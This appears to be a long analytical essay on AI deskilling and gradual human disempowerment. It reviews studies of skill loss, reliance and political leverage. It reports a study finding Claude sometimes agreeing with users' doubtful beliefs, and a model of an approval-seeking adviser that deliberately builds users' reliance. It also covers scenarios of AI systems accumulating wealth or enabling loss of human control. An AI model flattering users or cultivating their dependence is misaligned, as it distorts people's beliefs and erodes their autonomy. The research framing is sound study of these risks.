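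*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
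|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any deskilling might wear off once doctors stop using it. But the trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some harm.

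Sánchez (2026) concludes in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. The review doesn't cover the Norwegian trial, but the trial doesn't change that conclusion.

Pilots have long worked with automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

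*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that recent practice mattered more to manual flying than total experience did. Long-haul pilots, who land far less often, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots.

Airlines can help pilots keep their manual skills. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, and pilots have to pass regular simulator checks. Flying also became much safer over the decades in which automation spread, so some loss of manual skill may have been worth accepting.

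### When AI does the practice

A learner is more at risk than an experienced doctor, because she has no earlier skill to fall back on. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some students practised mathematics problems with only their notes and textbook. Others also had either a standard chatbot or one that had guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. All of them then took an exam without any of these aids.

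According to the summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), the standard chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had practised without AI. The chatbot that gave hints also raised practice grades, and it neither lowered nor clearly raised exam grades.

Adults learning at work show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library called Trio, which they had never used. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, on reading code and on finding errors in it. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The largest gap was on finding errors. (The gap of 17 percentage points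 makes the AI group's average a quarter lower, so it is a bigger relative loss than the 17% in the Turkish exam.)

The programmers with AI also weren't significantly faster. Some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways the programmers used the assistant.

| How the programmer used AI | Average quiz score | Average minutes taken |
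|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 39% | 19.5 |
| Relied on it more and more | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 24% | 31 |

These results are too limited to show that AI is harmless to learners who ask for explanations. Only 26 people had AI, so each row describes just a few of them. They also chose how to use it, so those who asked the most questions may have been the keenest to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measures what people picked up in about an hour, not what they would know after a year.

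Longer studies suggest that the effect varies widely between people. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) with patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them scored either well or poorly. It seems that AI helped some of them learn, while others relied on it instead of learning.

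Yao also followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The data don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users whose signs of AI use were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Users who had entered elite contests that ban AI showed no significant association.

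At one of these contests, among teams whose members had joined Codeforces in the AI era, those whose members had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern scored higher. That result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds select for people who use AI to practise more rather than less. This is plausible, but talented programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt, and the 6% loss among ordinary users is small.

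### Learning from machines

AI can also teach well. Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, which was given worked solutions and revealed them step by step. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) found that six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. However, the Harvard students took their test right after the lesson. The Nigerian comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain there may have come from extra teaching time.

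Two studies of people at work provide similar evidence. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it, though the study covers only six people. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) provide stronger evidence from call-centre staff. When their AI assistant broke down, staff who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they had it, so they must have learned something from its suggestions.

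Chess and Go players have kept learning long after machines surpassed them. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. One year's gain raises a player's expected score against an opponent who was previously their equal from 50% to just under 52%, so it takes several years to matter much.

Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After AI surpassed the best humans, the players' moves improved markedly and they tried more new moves. AI judged the quality of the moves, so a player who had only memorised a program's openings would be rated as better. But the new moves also tended to be good, which suggests that players did more than copy.

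These games are strong evidence against the idea that people stop learning whatever a machine does better. They are weaker evidence about work, because tournaments ban computers. A player who lets a program do her thinking at home will lose at the tournament, so she has a reason to learn from it instead. An insurer wants claims judged and doesn't mind whether a trainee or a program judges them. Chess players are also a small minority who chose the game because they enjoy it.

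### Training that no longer pays

Most people train for work partly because it pays. Suppose a course costs $60,000 and raises a student's pay by $10,000 a year for 30 years. At a discount rate of 4%, the extra pay is worth about $173,000 today, so the course is an excellent investment. Now suppose that each year there is a chance h that AI takes over the work and the extra pay stops for good. The expected value becomes

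$10,000 × Σ ((1 − h)/1.04)^t, summed over the years t = 1 to 30

| Yearly chance that AI takes over | Value of the extra pay | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $173,000 | $113,000 |
| 5% | $99,000 | $39,000 |
| 10.7% | $60,000 | $0 |
| 15% | $45,000 | −$15,000 |

At a 15% risk the student doesn't take the course, even though AI can't necessarily do the work yet and may never be able to. If the true risk is 5% but she believes it is 15%, she gives up an expected gain of $39,000, and society loses a skilled worker it could have used. Such mistakes are easy to make. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and would have had a serious shortage if students had followed his advice.

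Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Firms may do it too. A firm that expects AI to judge claims within three years has little reason to start a four-year training scheme.

The example leaves out some reasons to keep training. As with the displaced clerk, AI tutoring could make training worthwhile again, here by cutting the cost of the course below $45,000. The skill might also pay more while it lasts, and an extra $13,500 a year would cover the original cost. Finally, the $10,000 is the difference between her pay with and without the course, so it grows if AI lowers pay for unskilled work first.

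Students can also switch subjects, so a fall in applications for computing courses wouldn't show that people had stopped learning. Some may be training as nurses instead. The incentive to learn would weaken in general, as Hendrycks and Mazeika fear, only if the risk of automation were high in nearly every occupation. Today's AI doesn't create that much risk, though AGI could.

### How juniors become experts

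People who want to learn may still find nobody to teach them. Firms have traditionally trained beginners in exchange for simple work. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) analyses what happens when AI does that work instead. Beginners usually can't afford to pay cash for training, and they can take what they learn to a rival, so the firm needs to recover its costs while they learn.

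Suppose a trainee claims handler earns €30,000 a year, takes up €10,000 of an expert's time, and does routine work worth €40,000, so the firm breaks even. If AI can do the same work for €5,000, the trainee's work is worth only €5,000 to the firm, and it loses €35,000 a year by employing her. Even if she worked for nothing, the firm would lose €5,000.

But AI may make experts more productive and better paid, which would give trainees more reason to borrow for their training or accept low pay for longer. Governments can also pay for training, as the American government does for many hospital doctors. So juniors could still become experts, but firms may no longer train them as a by-product of routine work.

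Ide (2025) argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that the damage accumulates across generations. Young workers pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside experts, so training fewer of them now leaves fewer experts to teach the next generation. Firms that stop hiring juniors save money immediately, while most of the losses fall on people who haven't started work yet. Ide roughly estimates that automating entry-level work could reduce long-run growth in American output per head by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year, which would leave output per head 1.5% to 10% lower after 30 years than it would otherwise have been.

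Fewer junior hires now will mean fewer experts later, even if remote work rather than AI caused the fall in hiring. The cause therefore matters less here than it did for the question of whether AI is replacing people.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how even written knowledge could disappear. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A programmer who works out why her code fails solves her own problem and also adds a little to what programmers generally know, for example by posting the answer online. If AI gives her a fix for her particular case, she makes less effort and contributes less. Her decisions improve today, but general knowledge shrinks, which makes effort less rewarding for the next person. If AI's advice is accurate enough and people's effort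 responds strongly enough to it, general knowledge in the model eventually falls to nothing.

Evidence from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. But Yao cites a study in which access to ChatGPT led users to give more answers, though shorter ones. The complete collapse in the model also depends on the assumption that only people add to general knowledge. If AI could do research and add to it too, that knowledge would survive, but people might understand less and less of it.

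### Letting AI judge

People can hand over their judgement as well as their work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone might ask Claude whether her partner is a bad person and accept its answer, or send him a break-up message Claude wrote that doesn't say what she means.

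One conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, usually because Claude agreed with something doubtful that the user already believed. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, at more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in below 1% of those about software development.

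They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. About one conversation in 2,100 contained evidence that the user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and about one in 5,600 contained evidence that the user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some people had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

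These are small shares of a very large number of conversations. The conversations all come from a single week, so they can't show whether anyone's judgement is getting weaker. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. A Claude model classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one severity level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, which isn't a demanding test on a four-level scale.

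The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes risks to human autonomy. It cites early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias.

Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe potential better ratings than average. This matters because companies use such ratings to train AI. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that wants approval and whose advice people can always ignore. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one period to the next according to

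ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the advice builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades.

Suppose a driver starts asking AI for directions, and her reliance on it builds at a rate η of 5% a week and fades at a rate δ of 1% a week. After a year she follows its route about 80% of the time, without ever having decided to give up choosing her own. If the AI then stops building her reliance, she still follows its route nearly half the time a year later.

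In Oberman's model, building reliance is an investment for the adviser, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, the best strategy for winning approval doesn't invest in reliance when sessions last 15 rounds, but does when they last 16. Making the AI forget the user often enough removes the incentive to invest. The model shows how reliance could grow without anyone choosing it. It doesn't show how fast reliance grows, because it is deliberately simple and nobody has measured its parameters η or δ for real users.

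### Which skills matter for control?

People have lost many skills with little harm, such as shoeing horses and using slide rules. Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies and found that pupils who used calculators in lessons generally did no worse on tests taken without them, despite teachers' earlier fears that calculators would ruin arithmetic. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if she can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation, because she can still go where she wants.

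Whether people can safely let a skill lapse depends on their situation. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, because an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system. A warship's crew that loses the signal may have nobody to ask for directions, as a motorist usually would. The Navy needed only enough officers with the skill to get each ship home, so it didn't have to teach every sailor.

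Losing a skill threatens people's control if they would need it to notice that AI is wrong, overrule it or manage without it, and if too few people still have the skill and others couldn't relearn it in time. For programming, this suggests that reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts matter more than remembering how to type a command. Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz on that basis and left out questions that required people to write code.

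People may not be able to keep the skills they need to supervise AI if they let it do everything else. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own. The airline pilots had trouble recognising failed instruments even though supervising the automation was their job. If people learn to catch mistakes mainly by doing the work, some of them will have to keep doing work that AI could do.

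A few thousand engineers can keep the power grid's know-how on everyone's behalf. But people have to judge for themselves what they want and whether advice serves it, because anyone who did this for them would be taking over the decision. They can still use AI, as long as they form their own view before accepting its advice.

Schools and professions could let people practise with AI as long as they ban it in tests. Yao's results are consistent with this approach, and chess players have trained with computers and competed without them for decades. But a test gives people a reason to learn only if passing it leads to something they want, such as a title, a prize or a job.

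## Would people who are not needed for work lose political control?

Even skilled and thoughtful people could lose control if governments and companies no longer had a reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues think people have influence partly because others need them, so they see a substantial risk of this even if AI improves only gradually and nobody plots to seize power. Whether they are right depends on how people got their influence and whether people could keep it by other means, such as owning the machines.

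### How being needed protects people

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. Two kinds of control keep these systems serving people. People exercise one deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting firms. The other works without anyone intending it, because governments and firms depend on people. A government funded by income tax needs citizens who are healthy and educated enough to earn, and it needs officials and soldiers who will carry out its orders. Firms sell mostly to people who earn their money by working. In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70% of national output, and pay about 60%.

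If AI does the work, the second kind of control weakens. It is less obvious that the first must weaken too, because a clerk who loses her job keeps her vote. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect that it will. Politicians may come to rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing ones, so that voting them out changes little. A government that hardly needs its citizens' taxes loses less by restricting their rights. Soldiers and police can refuse to act against a crowd, even one that is overthrowing the government, but a government with autonomous weapons and good enough surveillance would have little to fear from such refusals.

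AI could also make existing faults worse. Companies already profit from material that holds people's attention but does them no good, and AI could find such material much faster. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, which has helped protect culture from the worst ideas, but an ideology that AI systems can spread can survive even if it ruins its followers.

A healthy state might restrain a harmful economy, but companies can also influence the state. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to sway governments and public opinion, and companies that gain from replacing people could do the same. If the economy, the state and culture all drift away from people's interests, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens.

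### Rich without influence, or unable to afford food

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or grow richer, but their share of the economy and their say in it shrink. Most economic activity might go into building computing infrastructure for purposes unrelated to them. People would still vote, but the important decisions would no longer depend on the result. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because firms stop making things that only people want.

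People whose incomes grow more slowly than the economy can end up unable to afford necessities if prices rise enough. Suppose a household earns €40,000 and spends €10,000 of it on food, heating and rent. The economy grows a hundredfold and the household's income triples to €120,000, so it is richer but has a far smaller share of output. If data centres and factories drive up the price of land and energy until the same necessities cost ten times as much, the household spends €100,000 on them and gets by. If they cost fifteen times as much, it needs €150,000 and can't pay, even if films and medical advice are almost free by then.

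### AI as the new oil

No state has yet stopped needing its people, but rentier states come closest. They live mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to put governments in the same position. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people either because they profit from it or because those people can threaten their power. An oil state earns little by educating its citizens, and the same would be true of a state that lived on taxes from AI companies.

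Drago and Laine think the effect would be stronger with AI than with oil, because an oil state still needs people in its army and offices, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If rich countries move towards relying on AI companies for revenue as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, that would be a sign that the effect has begun.

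Researchers disagree about how much harm oil does to democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: governments used oil money to keep taxes low and buy support, they spent it on security forces, and growth from oil didn't bring the social changes that usually favour democracy.

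But a country can be authoritarian for reasons unrelated to its oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they judged that resource income might have held back democracy in eight. It was associated with more democracy in 19, and they saw no clear pattern in the other 26.

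Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion. Most oil producers did become more democratic over time, but countries without oil democratised much faster. Comparing each oil producer only with its own past hides this difference. From 1940 to 1980, the two groups became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year, and five times as often when the threshold was $500.

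Andersen and Ross think the change came from the wave of nationalisations in the 1970s, though they say they can't prove it. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. According to one estimate they cite, governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

Their reply is convincing on the main point, but the effect is moderate. In their preferred model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one to five points out of 100 over five years, depending on when they assume the effect began. They think this understates the effect on autocracies, because the model also includes democracies. Other studies they cite find that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. Thad Dunning, cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found the reverse pattern in Latin America, where oil-rich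 countries have been more democratic than their neighbours.

For AI, this suggests that an autocracy with plenty of AI income may never have to give its people a say, while an established democracy has less to fear from the money itself. It also matters who receives the money. Oil did democracy no measurable harm while private companies took most of the profit. If AI companies compete so hard that none of them makes much profit, governments will have no great windfall to live on. If a few companies keep the profits, the danger is different. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that such companies could do the equivalent of calling a national strike, by cutting a country off from systems it depends on. (He presents this as part of an unlikely worst case.)

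### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway shows that a country can live well on oil and stay democratic. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. A 3% annual return would pay each of them about $9,000 a year without shrinking the fund. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that countries in a very different position could copy Norway.

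The democracies most likely to earn a lot from AI have long-established institutions, so Norway is a more relevant example for them than for a poor country that has just struck oil. It is still an incomplete test, because oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue and Norway needs its teachers, soldiers and taxpayers as much as any other country does. Its experience shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, but not what would happen if the state no longer needed its people.

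Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 per thousand to 109 over the same years, and most people stayed very poor. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine draw on, argue that the difference arose because some rulers feared revolt and so shared the money.

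Neither ruler needed his people for revenue, so economic need alone can't explain why Omanis did so much better. If Eibl and Hertog are right, an autocrat may still provide a decent life for people who have no economic value to him, as long as they are dangerous to him. Drago and Laine don't expect this protection to last once AI is advanced, because surveillance could expose a revolt before it began and cheap autonomous drones could defeat one that did begin.

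### How people won the vote

Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that democracies extended political rights and built schools largely because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. If so, people may lose those rights once states no longer need them to work or fight.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to the poor because they feared revolution. Elites could have offered money instead, but the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the danger had passed.

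For example, suppose the poor can credibly threaten revolt in only one year out of ten, and redistribution is worth €1,000 a year to each of them. If elites pay only in the years when they face that threat, their promise of redistribution is worth an average of €100 a year to each person. That won't prevent a revolt if a successful one would be worth €500 a year. Giving the poor the vote will prevent it, because they can then set taxes every year, including the years when they couldn't rebel.

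On this account, the vote depended partly on people's work, because workers who could stop the factories and soldiers who might change sides made the threat credible. Automating factories would remove part of that threat, and automating policing could remove most of the rest. Control over armed force would then matter more to people's political future than the unemployment rate.

Usefulness and fear don't explain every extension of the vote. In February 1918, near the end of the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, which fits the idea that the vote rewarded service. It also gave the vote to many women over 30, but the younger women who had staffed the munitions factories mostly had to wait until 1928. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, without a war or a serious threat of revolution. Campaigning and changing ideas about fairness must also have contributed.

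Taking the vote away is also harder than never granting it. A government that tries has to overcome courts, officials and an electorate that can still remove it. This may be why oil wealth seems to prevent new democracies but not destroy established ones. Kulveit and colleagues could accept all this, because they argue that the vote could lose its effect without anyone abolishing elections, as important decisions move elsewhere.

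### What pensioners show

Pensioners are good evidence that people can keep political power without working. The economy doesn't need most of them to work, but in Britain the basic state pension rises each year by the highest of price inflation, average pay growth and 2.5%, a guarantee many workers would like for their pay. Politicians are nervous about changing this because older people vote in large numbers.

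But pensioners live in a society that needs workers, and those workers pay for the pensions. They mostly accept the cost because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Many people also feel that pensioners have earned their income through decades of work. Someone who had never had a job, and whose payments came from the owners of data centres, couldn't appeal to either reason, because she wouldn't have earned the income through work and the owners wouldn't expect to end up in her position.

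Unemployed people can vote too, and they often fare worse. For four years, Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people on benefits, nearly all of whom could vote. They were a minority, and other voters had little reason to look closely. If AI did almost all the work, people living on state payments would be most of the electorate, and no party could win by promising to cut them off. They would have this advantage over today's unemployed as long as elections still decided who governs and governments still controlled the money.

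### Living on capital

People who own the machines might not need to rely on the state. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that if AI does all the work, nobody can get rich by working or founding a company. Everyone would have an equally good AI investment adviser and earn the same return, so their shares of total wealth would stay roughly the same. On this view, humanity could live forever as a landlord class, supported by income from what it owns.

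Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, replies that Europe's aristocrats were once in this position. They owned most of the land, then the main form of capital, and controlled the government. Within a century or two of the Industrial Revolution they had little power, even in countries where nobody overthrew them.

He thinks owners of today's capital could lose out for similar reasons. The most valuable assets may be of a new kind, as factories once were, and owners of the old kind will be slow to recognise them. They can't buy a share of everything, because growth comes largely from young firms that outsiders can't invest in, or that need little outside money. (Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, makes a similar point about today's markets, where a sultan can buy into a private AI company but an ordinary American's pension plan can't do so directly.)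 Investors also can't tell in advance exactly how much a new business will earn, so they can't charge it the full value of their money, and some of the gain goes to whoever runs it.

These leaks compound. Suppose the economy's capital keeps doubling, and each time newcomers capture a fraction ℓ of the gain that would have gone to the original owners. Each doubling then multiplies the original owners' share by 1 − ℓ/2. After ten doublings, the economy is about a thousand times larger.

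| Fraction of the gain that goes to newcomers | Original owners' share after ten doublings | Their wealth, as a multiple of what they started with |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 |
| 10% | 60% | 613 |
| 50% | 6% | 58 |

Millidge says incumbents can't keep their position unless they capture all the gain. That is true in the very long run, but if they missed only 1% of the gain, they would still own half of everything after 138 doublings, when the economy would have grown by a factor of more than 10⁴¹. His case depends on incumbents missing a large share. He guesses that they capture less than half the value today, which would put them in the bottom row of the table or worse. In that row, they would be 58 times as rich but own only 6% of the economy, which is clearly relative disempowerment. People who live on their capital also spend some of the returns, so their share would fall faster than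 the table shows.

The newcomers in the Industrial Revolution, however, were people. A commenter on Millidge's post points out that the aristocracy was never a single class with one interest, and a landowner who bought railway shares at the right time could do well while landowners in general declined. Humanity as a whole loses its share only if AI systems can accumulate wealth of their own, and the law doesn't currently let them own property. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AI that works for itself, and expects it to come from mistakes, malicious people or a slow increase in autonomy. He proposes preventing AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

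Such a ban would not address another of his objections, that shareholders could own the whole economy on paper and still decide very little. Shareholders have formal authority over a company, but its managers know far more about it and so have most of the real authority. If AI manages the company, shareholders may understand even less of what it does and have even less chance of stopping it.

Most people also own little capital, so even if human ownership kept humans in control, that control could rest with a small number of families.

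### Living on redistribution

Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone else. If AI makes the economy vastly larger, this would cost the owners very little. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a scenario in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people in other countries. Their wealth would have to double 16 times before that 1% could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. In an economy that doubled every six months, that would take eight years.

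So affordability may not be the main problem. *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, a blog post on an argument by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that giving people without jobs a basic income to live on is different from giving them power. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that redistribution can reduce people's power. A government that depends on taxes has to keep its citizens' cooperation. Redistribution would make up for people's weakness in the market, but they would have to stay in the government's favour to keep their payments, just as it had less need of them.

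Carvalho doubts that elites would support a basic income once they no longer needed workers, and notes that advanced economies built their welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolution. Trammell thinks that under full automation, a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. He adds that the tax would have to be global. Governments would therefore have to agree on it and keep to the agreement, including those that could attract a lot of capital by leaving.

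Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about promises also applies to a basic income granted after people have lost their leverage, because it would depend on the government's continued goodwill. People who expect to lose leverage would do better to use it now, while strikes and elections still give them influence, to obtain something harder to take back. That might be a constitutional right to a share of national income, or a public fund that the government can't spend without a referendum. Neither is completely safe, because a government that controls enough force can ignore a constitution.

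### A loyal adviser for everyone

Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates, systems that faithfully represent a person's interests and can keep up with an automated economy. A delegate could read a 2,000-page bill overnight and tell a voter how it would affect her, or notice that her pension fund had voted against her wishes. This would help people deal with the complexity that makes laws and companies hard to control.

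A loyal adviser wouldn't remove the pressure to cede decisions. In the earlier example of two rival insurers, each did better by giving its claims decisions to AI, whatever the other did. Even a perfectly loyal adviser to either insurer would therefore recommend doing so. If both followed that advice, they would end up worse off than if neither had. The same goes for two armies that automate out of fear of each other, even if each general's adviser is entirely honest.

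Loyal advisers might help rivals escape the trap by working out an agreement both would accept and watching for violations. Kulveit and colleagues also want better tools for bargaining and cooperation. But an agreement between the insurers still needs a court or regulator to enforce it, and rival armies have neither.

Advisers would probably also be unequal. If better advice takes more compute, a company that spends millions on its adviser will usually outwit a citizen who spends €20 a month on hers. A public system could give everyone the same adviser, but then the government would control it. Even the best adviser can't give people leverage they don't have. It could tell a clerk who has lost her job to AI which law would help her, but the government would still have no economic reason to pass it.

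### What would make the loss permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes delegating authority from losing it permanently, which happens only when people have no realistic way to restore their control. People can still take back authority, even after delegating a great deal of it, as long as they can replace the systems they depend on and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

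People who are not needed for work would lose political control only if several things happened at once. New governments would have to be unable to change course, either because elections no longer decided who governed or because the winners couldn't run the country without the same AI systems. People's refusal to work, pay taxes or serve in the army would have to do no damage. Force would have to be useless to them, and their property would have to give them no say over how others used it. An army that ran without people could bring about several of these conditions together, since a government that commanded one could cancel elections and seize property.

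The loss would also have to be worldwide. If people in even one large country kept control, they could preserve the knowledge of how to govern themselves and perhaps help others to recover it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such a country would struggle to compete, because it would have given up some of AI's economic and military benefits. How far it fell behind would depend on the size of those benefits.

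Finally, the new order would have to last without human help. Repressive governments have had to keep enough people alive and willing to serve them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. An automated state would escape this limit only if machines could mine the metals, make the chips, repair the power lines and build more machines. Machines currently depend on people at every one of these stages. As long as they do, people could stop the machines by refusing to maintain them, though enough people would have to refuse together and accept the consequences.

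## Would enfeeblement be bad if everyone were provided for?

Suppose AI meets everyone's needs, treats people kindly and can be relied on to keep doing so. People have good food, medicine and company. They have forgotten how to grow the food or treat the sick, and they don't mind. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that an enfeebled world is morally undesirable according to objective list theory, but they don't argue for that theory, and the main rival theories of wellbeing can give a different verdict.

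### Three theories of what is good for people

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful for getting something else. Hedonists think it is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants, whether or not one enjoys it. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* defines objective list theories as those on which some things can improve a person's life even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. Typical lists include knowledge, success, friendship and health.

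| Theory | People who don't mind being incapable | People who wish they were capable |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No loss, if life is as pleasant as before | A loss only as far as the wish makes them unhappy |
| Desire satisfaction | No loss | A loss, even if they are otherwise happy |
| Objective list | A loss of knowledge and achievement | The same loss |

Even on an objective list theory, the enfeebled world might be better than ours overall. Pleasure, health and friendship are usually on the list too, and someone who now cleans offices at night and can't afford a dentist might gain more than she lost. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't say how much knowledge and autonomy weigh against the other goods, which they would need to do to show that the enfeebled world is undesirable.

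Desire theories awkwardly imply that AI could make the loss of knowledge harmless by getting people to stop wanting knowledge. Happier Lives Institute describes a general objection to these theories, which is that people want things like friendship or success because they are valuable, not the other way round. If so, losing knowledge could still be bad for people who no longer wanted it. A desire theorist could reply that the only desires that should count are those people would have if they knew what life was like both with and without the knowledge.

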